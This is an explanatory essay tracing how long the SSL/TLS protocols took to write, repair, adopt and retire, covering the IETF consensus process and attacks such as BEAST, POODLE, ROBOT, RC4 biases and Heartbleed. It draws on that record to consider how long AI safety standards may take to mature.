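# How long security protocols took to mature, and what that suggests about timelines for AI safety standards

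## What are SSL and TLS, and what does it mean for a standard to mature?

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts traffic between web browsers and websites. A protocol is an agreed set of rules for exchanging messages between computers. Netscape, the company behind the leading browser of the mid-1990s, released the first public version in 1995 as Secure Sockets Layer (SSL). The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that writes internet standards, published its own version in 1999 and renamed it TLS. Email and many other services now use TLS too, and "https" at the start of a web address shows that the connection uses it.

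TLS has more than thirty years of drafts, attacks, corrections and measurements, nearly all with public dates. That makes it a useful case for considering how long standards in AI safety, a much younger field, may take to become dependable. The time TLS took to mature can be anything from three months to more than two decades, depending on what one counts, and choosing what to count requires some idea of what the protocol does.

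### What TLS protects, and how

*The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla), the current text of the standard, lists three protections. Confidentiality means only the two endpoints can read the data. Integrity means nobody can change the data on the way without detection. Authentication means the client, usually a browser, can confirm it has reached the right server. The server can optionally check the client's identity too. All three protections should hold even against an attacker who controls the whole network between the two computers. TLS does not hide how much data passes, and it does not assure users that the people running the website are honest.

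Every connection begins with a negotiation called the handshake. In TLS 1.3 it goes roughly like this:

1. The client sends a greeting that lists the TLS versions and encryption algorithms it supports. It normally includes its half of a key exchange.
2. The server picks a version and algorithms from that list and replies with its own half of the key exchange. Both computers can now work out the same secret keys, and they encrypt everything that follows.
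3. The server sends its certificate, together with a digital signature over the handshake.
4. Each side sends a check value that depends on the shared keys and on all the earlier messages. If somebody has tampered with the negotiation, the values will not match and the connection ends.
5. The two computers exchange the actual data, such as a web page or a card number, in encrypted records. Each record has its own integrity check.

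The classic key exchange, named after the cryptographers Diffie and Hellman, starts with a number g and a large prime p, both public. The client picks a secret number a and sends g^a mod p. The server picks a secret number b and sends g^b mod p. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, and both get g^(ab) mod p. An eavesdropper sees both messages but has no practical way to compute that result.

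The client cannot tell from that arithmetic whose g^b it received, so it also needs a certificate. A certificate is a signed file that ties a website's name to its cryptographic key. It is issued by a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust for this purpose. Anyone can copy a certificate, so the server must also sign the handshake with the matching private key. The TLS standard leaves it to the designers of software that runs on top of TLS to decide how to interpret certificates. Trust in website names therefore depends on institutions outside the protocol.

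A cipher suite is the set of cryptographic algorithms that two computers agree to use for a connection. Up to TLS 1.2, each suite covered key exchange, authentication, encryption and integrity checking. The number of registered suites grew to almost 200, according to *Coming of Age*, a study of six years of TLS traffic (Kotzias, Razaghpanah and colleagues, 2018). TLS 1.3 cut the list to modern algorithms that encrypt and check integrity together, and made key exchange and authentication separate choices.

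Because the two sides negotiate, an operator can add a new version or suite to a server without cutting off old clients, which never offer it. This also means that the handshake doesn't remove old options, so they remain available until someone switches them off.

### Who wrote it, and when

In late 1994, Netscape wanted people to shop on the web, but the web had no encryption. Ristić (2025), in *The Legend of Kipp Hickman*, recounts how the Netscape engineer Kipp Hickman designed and implemented SSL 2 in three months. SSL 1 was never released because of serious flaws, according to Security Boulevard's *TLS Security 2* (2019).

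Netscape moved quickly partly because it put the encryption in the browser and server software. It controlled both, so it didn't have to wait for banks or the makers of operating systems. *TLS*, a set of Columbia University course slides, calls this architecturally the worst solution, "with exactly one advantage: it was doable". The speed also had a drawback. Hickman later said that the designers had mostly worried about passive eavesdroppers and had added authentication, the defence against an impostor in the middle, at the last moment.

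SSL 3 followed with fixes in November 1996. By then Netscape and its rival Microsoft had reasons to let a neutral body take over, and on 26 November Freier, Karlton and colleagues (1996) gave the IETF the first draft of *The TLS Protocol Version 1.0*. Two of the four authors worked at Netscape, and the draft made no substantive change to the messages that SSL 3 software sent. The final version of *The TLS Protocol Version 1.0* (Dierks and Allen, 1999) calls the differences from SSL 3 "not dramatic", though large enough that the two protocols do not interoperate. Two years of committee work had changed the technology a little, but the larger change was that no single company now controlled the specification.

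The IETF has written every version since. The release dates of the six versions below come from Kotzias and colleagues. (Ristić puts the first browser with SSL 2 a month later, in March 1995.)

| Version | Released | Time since the previous entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL 2 | February 1995 | – | Netscape |
| SSL 3 | November 1996 | 1 year 9 months | Netscape |
| TLS 1.0 | January 1999 | 2 years 2 months | IETF, from Netscape's text |
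| TLS 1.1 | April 2006 | 7 years 3 months | IETF |
| TLS 1.2 | August 2008 | 2 years 4 months | IETF |
| TLS 1.3 | August 2018 | 10 years | IETF |
| TLS 1.3, revised text | July 2026 | 7 years 11 months | IETF |

TLS 1.3 came twenty-three and a half years after SSL 2. The gaps between versions were uneven. Three of the five lasted about two years each, and the other two, before TLS 1.1 and before TLS 1.3, make up almost three-quarters of the total. The length of a gap doesn't show how long the work took. Drafting filled less than half of the ten years before TLS 1.3, and for the rest of that time no successor to TLS 1.2 was in draft.

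### How the IETF reaches a decision

The IETF has no membership. Anyone can join a working group, and people take part as individuals, regardless of who employs them. *Making Decisions in IETF Working Groups* (Nottingham and Resnick, 2026), a proposal to write down current practice, explains that this openness rules out voting because anyone could stuff the ballot.

Working groups look instead for "rough consensus". In *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, Resnick (2014) says that a group's chair should spend less effort counting supporters and more examining objections. The group must understand and answer each technical objection, but it does not have to change the text to suit the objector. A sound, unanswered objection from one engineer can therefore hold up a document that a hundred others like, but objections without reasons cannot, however many people raise them. At meetings, a chair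 will sometimes ask people to hum for or against a proposal, which gives a rough sense of opinion without producing a number that somebody could mistake for a result.

Nottingham and Resnick treat postponing a decision as a legitimate outcome, so the time a standard takes depends on how many objections people raise and how quickly volunteers deal with them.

The revised text of TLS 1.3 has a dated record of its path to publication. The IETF publishes its standards in a numbered series called RFCs, and this one is RFC 9846. The working group received the first draft on 11 August 2020, according to the IETF's mailing-list archive (2020). The IETF's public log of the document's progress, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2025), records the steps that followed. The working group held its main call for consensus in March 2023, and the wider IETF had two weeks to comment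 in October 2024. The steering group, a committee of senior participants that votes by ballot, discussed the document in May 2025 and approved it on 11 August 2025, exactly five years after the first draft. Copy-editing and final checks took another eleven months. The RFC Editor's *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026) announced publication on 11 July 2026.

That is nearly six years for what Rescorla calls a "minor update". RFC 9846 keeps the version number 1.3 and works with existing TLS 1.3 software. It corrects errors, clarifies wording, and forbids software to reuse key-exchange values across connections or negotiate TLS 1.0 or 1.1. The participant who reported on the document to the steering group wrote that there had not been much controversy. The log shows months between one step and the next, and one of the assigned reviewers never replied. This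 suggests that the update took so long because nobody was in a hurry, so a long writing time does not necessarily mean that a standard was difficult to write.

### Four ways to time a standard

The IETF has two official maturity levels for standards, Proposed Standard and Internet Standard, defined in *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (Housley, Crocker and Burger, 2011). To move from the first to the second, a specification needs at least two independent implementations that work together and are widely used. It must have no known errors that would stop new software from working with old, and no unused features that add a lot of complexity. If the technology involves patents, separate parties must have managed to license it.

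These maturity levels are of little help in timing TLS. Housley and colleagues observe that the vast majority of specifications stay at the lower level, Proposed Standard, permanently. TLS 1.0 (Dierks and Allen) still carried most encrypted web traffic thirteen years after publication, but it never advanced beyond that level before the IETF moved it to Historic, the label for retired documents. RFC 9846 is also a Proposed Standard. A more serious problem is that none of the criteria for promotion mentions resistance to attack, so a protocol could meet all of them while criminals were reading its traffic.

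Published dates allow something more exact. Four intervals matter here, and each has its own start and finish.

Writing time is the time from a standard's first draft to its publication. TLS 1.0 took two years and two months, measured to the announcement in the RFC Editor's *RFC 2246 on The TLS Protocol Version 1.0* (1999). RFC 9846 took five years and eleven months. The nearest equivalent from before the IETF took over is Hickman's three months for SSL 2, which produced a protocol that Netscape had to replace in under two years.

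Repair time runs from the first public warning of a weakness, whether or not anyone has shown how to exploit it, to a published fix or ban. In September 2011, researchers disclosed BEAST, an attack that could decrypt some traffic under TLS 1.0 and older versions. TLS 1.1, which did not have the weakness, had been out since April 2006. Measuring from the attack would therefore give a negative repair time, because the fix came out more than five years earlier.

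BEAST also shows why publishing a fix is not enough. Adoption time is the time from a standard's publication until it reaches a stated share of real use. Kotzias and colleagues have the best early figures, drawn from records of 319 billion connections, mostly from universities and research networks in North America. In 2012, six years after TLS 1.1 came out, 90% of the connections still used TLS 1.0. Browser makers had by then worked around BEAST in their own software, which reduced users' exposure. By early 2018, 90% of connections used TLS 1.2, published in August 2008. TLS 1.2 therefore took up to nine and a half years to reach a 90% share in that sample. A lower threshold would give a shorter time, so an adoption time means very little without its percentage.

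Retirement time runs from a version's release to its formal ban. SSL 2 had a successor after 21 months, but the IETF did not ban it until 2011, sixteen years after its release. TLS 1.0 lasted twenty-two years, from 1999 to 2021. When the IETF calls a document obsolete, it means that a new document has replaced the text, and people may still use the old protocol. RFC 9846, for example, makes the TLS 1.2 specification obsolete but also sets new requirements for software that still uses TLS 1.2. Only a ban therefore counts as retirement. Any use after the ban is lingering use, which needs to be measured separately.

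How long TLS took depends on what is being measured. Writing TLS 1.0 took two years, getting TLS 1.2 into general use took nearly ten, and getting rid of TLS 1.0 took twenty-two. These periods overlap, so they cannot be added together. In 2012, for example, TLS 1.2 was already four years old, TLS 1.0 still carried nine in ten connections, and the IETF had banned SSL 2 only the year before.

### What an AI safety standard is

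An AI safety standard is a written requirement or procedure, voluntary or legally binding, meant to limit harm from AI systems. It might require a company to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, or to report serious incidents to a regulator. Dierks and Allen rank interoperability second among the goals of TLS, right after security. Programmers who have never seen each other's code should be able to write software that connects. A programmer who gets the message format wrong usually finds out at once, because the connection fails. AI safety standards have no such built-in test. A company that tests its model carelessly gets no error message, and the model runs just as well as before. Someone has to check, which takes verification infrastructure (auditors, logs, tests and institutions). A successful TLS connection, however, shows only that two programs follow the same format,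 which may itself be unsafe. Browsers and servers could connect over SSL 2 even though its handshake messages had no protection against tampering. For security, the designers of TLS also depended on people who looked for flaws.

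## How long did weaknesses last before they were repaired?

Repair times for the many published flaws in TLS ranged from less than a day to twenty-eight years. The seriousness of a flaw explains little of that range. Who had to change their software mattered more. Repairs usually came within months when one side of a connection could make them alone, but took years when both sides had to change or when the repair would cut off old software.

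The eight cases below fall into three kinds. A design flaw is a mistake in the specification, so software that follows the specification is still weak. A coding bug is a mistake in one program. A compatibility option is a weak feature that people knowingly keep so that old software can connect. A design flaw can become a compatibility option if people keep the old design after a better one exists.

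| Weakness | Kind | Entered | First public warning | Working attack | Fix or ban | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA key transport | Design flaw, later a compatibility option | 1995, SSL 2 | June 1998 | December 2017 (ROBOT, on live sites) | Patches June 1998; ban July 2026 | Same day (patches); 28 years (ban) |
| Predictable initialisation values | Design flaw | 1996, SSL 3 | February 2002 | September 2011 (BEAST) | April 2006, TLS 1.1 | 4 years 2 months |
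| Padding check that leaks timing | Design flaw | 1999, TLS 1.0 | 2002 | February 2003 | April 2006, TLS 1.1 (partial) | About 4 years |
| SSL 3 padding | Design flaw, later a compatibility option | 1996, SSL 3 | 2002 | Late 2014 (POODLE) | June 2015, ban on SSL 3 | About 13 years |
| RC4 encryption | Compatibility option | By 1996 | April 2001 | March 2013 (in experiments) | February 2015, ban | 13 years 10 months |
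| Export-grade keys | Compatibility option | 1990s | 1996 | March 2015 (FREAK) | April 2006, dropped from TLS 1.1 | Over 9 years |
| Renegotiation | Design flaw | 1996, SSL 3 | November 2009 | November 2009 | February 2010, extension | 3 months |
| Heartbleed | Coding bug | 2012, OpenSSL | April 2014 | April 2014 | April 2014, patch | Same day |

The warnings about SSL 3 padding and export-grade keys each described a class of attack rather than the exact attack that later worked. Counting from a more specific warning would shorten those two repair times.

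### Design flaws

The BEAST attack exploited how SSL 3 and TLS 1.0 began encrypting each record. Both often used cipher block chaining (CBC), which splits data into blocks and combines each block with the previous encrypted one before encrypting it. The first block has no predecessor, so the sender supplies a starting block, the initialisation value, which outsiders should not be able to predict. In these versions, the sender reused the last encrypted block of the previous record, which anyone watching the connection had already seen. An attacker who could also make the browser send chosen text could therefore test guesses about a secret, such as the cookie that keeps a user logged in.

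Van der Merwe's doctoral thesis, *An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol* (2018), traces the flaw to a 1995 observation by the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway, before SSL 3 existed. The CERT Coordination Center, a clearing house for security warnings at Carnegie Mellon University, dates the flaw's public disclosure to 8 February 2002 and credits Wei Dai and Bodo Möller with spotting it in SSL and TLS (*SSL 3.0 and TLS 1.0 allow chosen plaintext attack in CBC modes*, 2011). TLS 1.1 removed the flaw in 2006, four years after that disclosure and eleven after Rogaway's observation. The fix needed a new protocol version because both computers had to handle the starting blocks differently.

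CBC's padding was another weakness. CBC works on whole blocks, so the sender fills up the last one with padding, and the receiver checks the padding after decrypting. TLS added its integrity code before the padding and encryption, so the receiver had to process the padding before it could tell whether the message was genuine. *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (Vaudenay, 2002) showed that the receiver's reaction to bad padding can leak information about the data. By February 2003, researchers at the Swiss institute EPFL had a timing attack on TLS (The Register, 2003). It worked on secrets that a program sends repeatedly, such as an email password, so card numbers, which a shopper normally sends once, were at little risk.

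The IETF's working group responded in TLS 1.1 by telling implementers to make good and bad padding take about the same time to process. It knew a small timing difference remained but believed nobody could exploit it. In 2013, AlFardan and Paterson exploited it in an attack called Lucky 13. According to van der Merwe, removing the difference properly took roughly 500 lines of new code in OpenSSL, a widely used free library that implements TLS. She argues that, in hindsight, replacing the whole construction earlier would have been less work and done less damage to the protocol's reputation.

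The renegotiation flaw, which concerned authentication, was repaired much faster. Up to version 1.2, two computers could run a new handshake inside an existing connection, but nothing tied the new handshake to what came before. A server could therefore treat an attacker's data as the start of an honest client's data. Ray and Dispensa found this flaw in August 2009, and Martin Rex found it independently and raised it on the working group's mailing list that November. By February 2010 the IETF had published a mandatory extension that links the two handshakes. Servers ignore extensions they do not recognise, as Kotzias and colleagues explain, so a corrected browser could still connect to an uncorrected server. The repair held for four years, until the Triple Handshake attack got round it in 2014 by combining renegotiation with the shortcut for resuming an earlier session. No published analysis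 had considered how those features interact.

### Options kept for compatibility

The weakness in RSA key transport lasted the longest. In TLS 1.2 and earlier, the client could skip the Diffie-Hellman exchange, pick a secret itself and send it to the server, encrypted with the server's public RSA key. RSA encryption needs padding, and TLS used a format called PKCS #1. In 1998, Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard* showed that if a server reveals whether each message it receives is correctly padded, an attacker can learn one bit per attempt and, with enough attempts, recover the secret and read the session.

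The first response was quick. The CERT Coordination Center (1998) published an advisory on 26 June, and Microsoft, Netscape and others had patches ready. CERT noted that each attack exposed a single session but not the server's private key. Three weeks later, a message on the ietf-smime mailing list, *Information on PKCS #1 vulnerability and update* (1998), announced a draft revision of PKCS #1 that recommended a safer padding format, OAEP.

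By July 1998, server operators could install a patch, and a better design was available to the IETF. The IETF chose the patch and kept the old padding in TLS 1.0. Servers were to continue with a random value when the padding was wrong, so that an attacker would see no difference. TLS 1.1 and 1.2 also kept the old padding, to stay compatible with earlier versions, and added more instructions for hiding errors.

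The instructions were hard to follow. A correction in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2015) records that the TLS 1.0 countermeasure itself opened a possible timing leak, which the IETF did not address until TLS 1.2. In March 2003 the Czech cryptographers Klima, Pokorny and Rosa published a variant of the attack that used a different signal from the server. Two-thirds of the randomly chosen servers they tested were vulnerable, according to the cryptography company Certicom.

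*The ROBOT Attack* (Böck, Somorovsky and Young) found that slight variations of the original attack still worked nineteen years later on 27 of the hundred most popular web domains, including Facebook's and PayPal's. As proof, the team signed a message with Facebook's private key. *Return of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)* (Böck, 2017) made the findings public on 12 December 2017. At least seven vendors had coding bugs that allowed the attack, but the team blamed the designers' decision to keep the weak mode and surround it with ever more complicated countermeasures.

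The team recommended disabling RSA key transport. They thought this would cause little disruption, since the network company Cloudflare had told them that only about one percent of its connections used it. However, some discontinued Cisco devices supported nothing else, and Cisco would not issue a fix. TLS 1.3 dropped RSA key transport in 2018, but TLS 1.2 allowed it until 16 July 2026, when the IETF published Aviram (2026), *Deprecating Obsolete Key Exchange Methods in TLS 1.2 and DTLS 1.2*. Aviram observes that variants of Bleichenbacher's attack appear every few years. Even a careful operator isn't necessarily safe, because one vulnerable server exposes every other server that shares its RSA key.

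The ban took twenty-eight years, during which the IETF relied on thousands of programmers to get a difficult patch right. A correctly patched server was safe from the known forms of the attack, provided it did not share its key with a vulnerable one, so not every TLS connection was exposed for the whole period.

In the 1990s, US rules limited the strength of encryption in exported products, so SSL and TLS included "export-grade" cipher suites with short keys. Kotzias and colleagues describe these suites as giving roughly 40 bits of security, which means an attacker has about a trillion possibilities to try. Modern computers can do that easily. The US relaxed the rules around 2000 and the IETF dropped the suites from TLS 1.1 in 2006, but servers that still ran TLS 1.0 often kept accepting them.

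In March 2015 researchers disclosed FREAK, which pushed a connection down to export-grade RSA keys. It relied partly on a bug in some clients, which accepted a short key they had not asked for. Logjam, disclosed on 20 May, did the same to Diffie-Hellman exchanges and relied on a flaw in the protocol. The server's signature covered the Diffie-Hellman values but not the rest of the handshake, so the client could not use it to detect changes to the negotiation. Confidentiality failed in both cases because the attacker could interfere with the choice of algorithms. David Wagner and Bruce Schneier had described an early form of this kind of attack in 1996, and Van der Merwe thinks later designers either forgot the warning or ignored it. For the export suites themselves, she blames poor choices by the people who wrote and ran the software, not the IETF, which had removed the suites nine years before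 FREAK.

POODLE also depended on SSL 3, which the IETF had already replaced. SSL 3 did not specify what most of the padding should contain, so a receiver could not tell whether somebody had changed it, which let an attacker recover encrypted data. TLS 1.0 had specified the padding more strictly since 1999. But browsers would retry with SSL 3 when a handshake failed, because some faulty servers could not handle anything newer, and an attacker on the network could make a handshake fail on purpose. *Summarizing Known Attacks on Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram TLS (DTLS)* (Sheffer, Holz and Saint-Andre, February 2015) listed POODLE as having no known mitigation. The only real remedy was to stop using SSL 3, which the IETF banned in June 2015.

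### A coding bug

Heartbleed was a bug in OpenSSL, not a flaw in the design of TLS. A programmer left out a check on the length of a message, so from 2012 anyone could request too much data from an affected server and receive nearby contents of its memory, which could include passwords or the server's private key. That made Heartbleed more dangerous than most of the design flaws above, and it was also much easier to exploit.

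The OpenSSL project released a fix for Heartbleed in April 2014, on the day the flaw was publicly announced. The fix did not change the messages that computers exchange, so each operator could install it without waiting for anyone else. Kotzias and colleagues name Heartbleed as one of the few cases in which TLS operators reacted very quickly.

The same-day repair time makes the process look faster than it was, because the developers knew about the bug before the public did and it had already been in the code for two years. Even so, two years is far less than the decade or more that RC4 and SSL 3 padding remained in use after someone had published a warning.

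### Why warnings waited for a working attack

In five of the eight cases, nine years or more passed between the first warning and the demonstration in the table. There were similar delays elsewhere in TLS. John Kelsey described in 2002 how compressing data before encryption can reveal its contents, and the CRIME attack used this in 2012. Cryptographers published collisions in the hash function MD5 in 2005, showing that they could produce two messages with the same fingerprint. TLS 1.2 nevertheless allowed signatures based on MD5 alone in 2008, although earlier versions had combined it with a second function. The SLOTH attack exploited this in 2016. According to Van der Merwe, the people who maintain and run TLS repeatedly seem to need a working attack before they adopt a safer design.

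BEAST is the best-documented example. Microsoft's *Taming the Beast (Browser Exploit Against SSL/TLS)* describes the flaw as known but "considered theoretically impractical" until Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo demonstrated their attack. That belief had once been reasonable, because the attacker must insert chosen text into the victim's encrypted connection, which seems far-fetched if two computers are only exchanging messages. The cryptography hadn't changed since 2002, but by 2011 browsers routinely ran programs supplied by whatever site the user visited, and Duong and Rizzo used such a program to insert the text.

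Compatibility problems also delayed the repair. ImperialViolet's *Chrome and the BEAST* (2011), a post by an engineer on Google's browser, explains that Chrome had once tried a known workaround, sending an empty record before each real one. The standard allowed this, but some faulty servers misbehaved. After Duong and Rizzo privately warned the browser makers, Google tried the workaround again and had to reverse it again. TLS 1.1 would have solved the problem, but common software libraries still did not support it five years after publication. Even with that support, an attacker could have switched the protection off by exploiting the browser's fallback to SSL 3, which POODLE also exploited three years later.

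The Chrome engineer also argued that BEAST was not the most urgent problem. The attacker had to be on the victim's network, typically the same wireless network, and also needed a flaw in a browser plug-in. Somebody in that position had easier options, such as keeping the user on an unencrypted version of the site. This is a fair argument for fixing the easily exploited flaws first, because engineers have limited time. It works less well for a standard that takes years to replace, because by the time an attack on the old design becomes easy, it is too late to start deploying a new one.

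Van der Merwe points out that researchers used to earn the most recognition by breaking a published protocol. Until TLS 1.3, there was no comparable reward for removing a weakness from a draft.

The record supports treating any judgement that an attack is impractical as temporary. Sheffer and colleagues quote a saying attributed to the US National Security Agency, that attacks always get better and never get worse. The record doesn't show that every warning deserves an immediate response. These eight weaknesses are well known because somebody eventually exploited them, and a list of warnings that came to nothing might be much longer.

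### From BEAST to RC4

When BEAST appeared, operators wanted a fix they could apply that week. The flaw affected CBC, and the main alternative that most software supported was RC4, a cipher that does not use blocks. On 27 September 2011, four days after the demonstration, the CERT Coordination Center advised operators to make their servers prefer RC4, which required changing one setting. CERT also suggested TLS 1.1 and 1.2, but those helped only if both the browser and the server supported them.

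RC4 already had a poor reputation. It generates a stream of bytes, the keystream, and combines each data byte P_i with a keystream byte Z_i to produce the encrypted byte C_i = P_i ⊕ Z_i. If all 256 values of Z_i are equally likely, C_i reveals nothing about P_i. In 2001, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir published evidence that some values occur more often than they should. Someone who sees the same secret encrypted enough times can use those small differences to work it out. CERT itself noted that RC4 was not on the list of ciphers approved for systems that must meet the US government's cryptographic standard.

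In *RC4 in TLS is broken*, Ivan Ristić (2013) recalls that he and others switched to RC4, though "grudgingly", because nobody at the time knew how to exploit its weaknesses. By March 2013, RC4 accounted for about half of all TLS traffic, by some estimates. That month AlFardan, Bernstein and colleagues announced attacks on RC4 as used in TLS. The most effective countermeasure they gave was to stop using the cipher.

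These attacks were still hard to carry out. Sheffer and colleagues put the requirement at 2^26 (about 67 million) sessions, or some 14 billion encryptions of the same data. Judged only on what people could do in 2011, the advice to use RC4 was defensible, because the cipher it replaced had a working attack and RC4 did not. But the advice depended on nobody improving a line of research that was already ten years old.

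Operators then had no good option. ImperialViolet's *ChaCha20 and Poly1305 for TLS* (October 2013) reported that nearly all connections used either CBC or RC4, and that both had serious problems. CBC's could be mitigated. Browser makers had by then found a workaround for BEAST that caused fewer failures, splitting each record so that the first byte travelled separately, and Lucky 13 could be mitigated with complicated code. RC4's biases are part of the cipher, so no patch could remove them. The modern ciphers that avoided both problems needed TLS 1.2, which most software did not yet support.

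Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had once given similar advice in an undated notice about the earlier padding attack. It told administrators of some servers to disable TLS until they had a corrected version and to leave SSL 3 on. SSL 3 was less exposed to that attack, but POODLE later broke it beyond repair.

The IETF banned RC4 in all versions of TLS on 18 February 2015, with Popov (2015), *Prohibiting RC4 Cipher Suites*. The ban took seven months to write from the first draft in July 2014, according to the security company Tripwire. Most of the fourteen years since the first warning had therefore passed before anyone started drafting. One obstacle was that browser makers could not disable RC4 because so many servers relied on it, according to slides for an IETF meeting in March 2014. Some server operators had adopted RC4 because they followed the advice on BEAST.

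## Why did old versions stay in use for so long?

The IETF has banned four versions of SSL and TLS, each roughly 15 to 22 years after its release. When each was banned, a better version had been out for more than twelve years. The bans came late mainly because a browser or website that dropped an old version early risked losing users and gained little security.

The table gives each version's retirement time. The last column starts the clock later, when the version's successor came out.

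| Version | Released | Successor released | Formal ban | Retirement time | Time from successor to ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL 2 | February 1995 | November 1996 | March 2011 | 16 years 1 month | 14 years 4 months |
| SSL 3 | November 1996 | January 1999 | June 2015 | 18 years 7 months | 16 years 5 months |
| TLS 1.0 | January 1999 | April 2006 | March 2021 | 22 years 2 months | 14 years 11 months |
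| TLS 1.1 | April 2006 | August 2008 | March 2021 | 14 years 11 months | 12 years 7 months |
| TLS 1.2 | August 2008 | August 2018 | None by December 2026 | Over 18 years so far | Over 8 years so far |

TLS 1.0 has the longest retirement time partly because it had no successor for its first seven years. The four retirement times are closer together when measured from the release of each version's successor. At that pace, the IETF would ban TLS 1.2 between 2031 and early 2035. This is only a rough guide, since it rests on four cases and the IETF banned two of those versions in a single document.

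### What a formal ban does

*Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (Moriarty and Farrell, 2021) is the most recent ban. It requires a computer that receives an opening message marked with either version to reply with an error and close the connection. In earlier guidance, the IETF had said only that software "should not" negotiate these versions, which in IETF usage allows exceptions. The ban also amended 84 other RFCs, because the old versions were written into standards for email, internet telephony and much else. Some of those standards still recommended TLS 1.0 as the version that would provide "the broadest interoperability".

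A patch could not have fixed the two versions. Both rely on SHA-1, an ageing hash function, to detect tampering with the handshake, and neither lets the connecting computers choose a stronger one. SSL 3 had a similar problem. *Deprecating Secure Sockets Layer Version 3.0* (Barnes, Thomson and colleagues, 2015) explains that the fixes for several of its flaws work through extensions, which SSL 3 does not have.

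The IETF cannot enforce a ban. Moriarty and Farrell acknowledge that some systems still in use cannot use TLS 1.2, and that anyone who follows the ban will lose contact with them. They leave operators to weigh that loss against the security risk when deciding how quickly to comply. They also describe the ban as "additional justification" for developers who want to drop the old versions, so it is partly meant to give engineers an argument to take to their managers.

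The bans also came after most people had moved on. By mid-2014, a year before its ban, SSL 3 had almost vanished from the traffic that Kotzias and colleagues recorded. TLS 1.0 was down to 2.8% of connections in February 2018, three years before its ban. This suggests that the time to retire a version depended mainly on how long it took until hardly anyone would object, as one would expect from the IETF, which decides by answering objections. The cipher RC4 is a partial exception. The IETF banned it in February 2015, before Chrome, Firefox and Safari had removed it, though its use was already falling.

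### TLS 1.2 is frozen but still allowed

The RFC Editor's *RFC 9851 on TLS 1.2 is in Feature Freeze* (2026) announced on 15 July that the IETF will approve no further changes to TLS 1.2 except urgent security fixes and two kinds of routine label that applications need. The working group will decide which fixes count as urgent.

The freeze matters most for protection against quantum computers. A large enough one, if someone builds it, could break the key exchanges and signatures that TLS has traditionally used. *TLS 1.2 is in Feature Freeze* (Salz and Aviram, 2026) states that the IETF will never specify quantum-resistant cryptography for TLS 1.2, so anyone who wants that protection will have to move to TLS 1.3.

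A freeze avoids the main difficulty with a ban because it doesn't disconnect anyone. Existing TLS 1.2 software keeps working, while the reasons to replace it grow over time. Some pressure to upgrade also comes from outside the IETF. How's My SSL?, a service that rates the security of web clients, announced in *TLS 1.3, 1.2, and post-quantum ranking changes* (2026) that it would mark TLS 1.2 connections "Improvable" from 14 June and "Bad" from 14 December 2026.

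### How use fell faster than support

An old version can disappear from everyday traffic while a large share of servers still accept it. Kotzias and colleagues could see both because they combined three kinds of data:

- **Connections.** The traffic records, which run from February 2012 to March 2018, show which versions and ciphers people's software actually used.
- **Server scans.** The scanning project Censys contacted servers across the whole IPv4 address space, the older and larger part of the public internet. Its scans, available from August 2015, show what servers would accept if a client asked.
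- **Client fingerprints.** Programs list their supported algorithms in characteristic ways when they open a connection. The team matched 1,684 such patterns to known software, enough to identify the source of 69% of the connections that had the necessary detail.

The gap between use and support was large for every old option they examined.

| Option | Share of actual connections | Support that remained |
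|---|---|---|
| SSL 3 | Under 0.01% (February 2018) | Under 25% of servers (May 2018), down from over 45% (September 2015) |
| RC4 | Almost none (March 2018), down from 60% (August 2013) | 39.9% of client fingerprints (March 2018) |
| 3DES, a cipher from the 1970s | 0.3% (2018) | Clients offered it in 69% of connections (2018) |
| Export-grade suites | 677 connections in total (2018) | Clients offered them in 1% of connections (2018), down from 28% (2012) |

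The September 2015 figure for SSL 3 came three months after the formal ban. Nearly three years later, almost a quarter of servers still accepted a protocol that had been obsolete since 1999.

The 39.9% figure for RC4 counts distinct patterns of client software, so a phone app that hardly anyone uses counts as much as a popular browser. Most people's browsers had dropped RC4 by then, but the figure shows that many programs still offered it. Kotzias and colleagues think that much of this software offers unsafe ciphers without its developers realising.

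A browser that offers a weak cipher can end up using it, because the server chooses from the browser's list. In May 2018, 3.4% of servers, or about 1.3 million, still chose RC4 from the list that a 2015 version of Chrome would have sent, even though the list included much stronger ciphers. One of these servers hosted the website of one of Iran's largest banks. When the team removed RC4 from the list, the bank's server chose a modern cipher instead.

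Heartbleed, the coding bug in OpenSSL, shows how much of this delay remains when compatibility is not an issue. An estimated 24% or more of servers were vulnerable when the bug became public in April 2014. The share fell below 2% within a month, but 0.32% of servers were still vulnerable in May 2018. The patch did not stop any old client from connecting, so fear of losing users cannot explain why those servers were left unpatched. Either nobody was maintaining them or their operators did not know about the problem.

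The measured connections are mostly North American, and networks with more old phones could easily have kept more old traffic. Kotzias and colleagues argue that the sample is large enough to be representative in many respects, but a large sample can still be skewed by where it comes from. The server scans do not have this problem, because they covered addresses worldwide.

### The cost of going first

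Browser makers and website operators each had a reason to wait for the other. Kotzias and colleagues write that browser makers hesitate to remove old ciphers partly because a user who can't open a site may switch to a rival browser that can. Website operators worry about shutting out visitors with old software. Android 2.3, for example, supports no version newer than TLS 1.0. In 2018 it ran on only 0.3% of the devices that connected to Google's app store, but with more than two billion Android devices in use, that still meant about six million devices.

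The lost visitors and complaints from switching off an old version all fall on the operator, who can less easily see the benefit. Modern browsers never request SSL 3, so most visitors get the same connection whether or not the server still accepts it. An attacker may find a way to exploit the old option, as happened with export-grade suites, but until then the operator sees no sign of a problem.

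Abandoned devices also keep old versions in use. Phones, printers and even light bulbs now use TLS, and many manufacturers stop updating products that people still use. There is some evidence of this in the fingerprints, about 1,200 of which stayed unchanged for more than 1,200 days. Together, these accounted for 22% of the connections that could be fingerprinted. Kotzias and colleagues conclude that most of this software had probably not been updated since 2014. Its owners could not have moved to a newer version of TLS without replacing the program or the device.

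In other cases there was no good reason to keep an old option. Some administrators had not kept up with the changes, and the reversal of the advice on RC4 had not helped. Kotzias and colleagues suggest that software should turn old options off by default. An administrator who never looks at the settings would then have a safe configuration.

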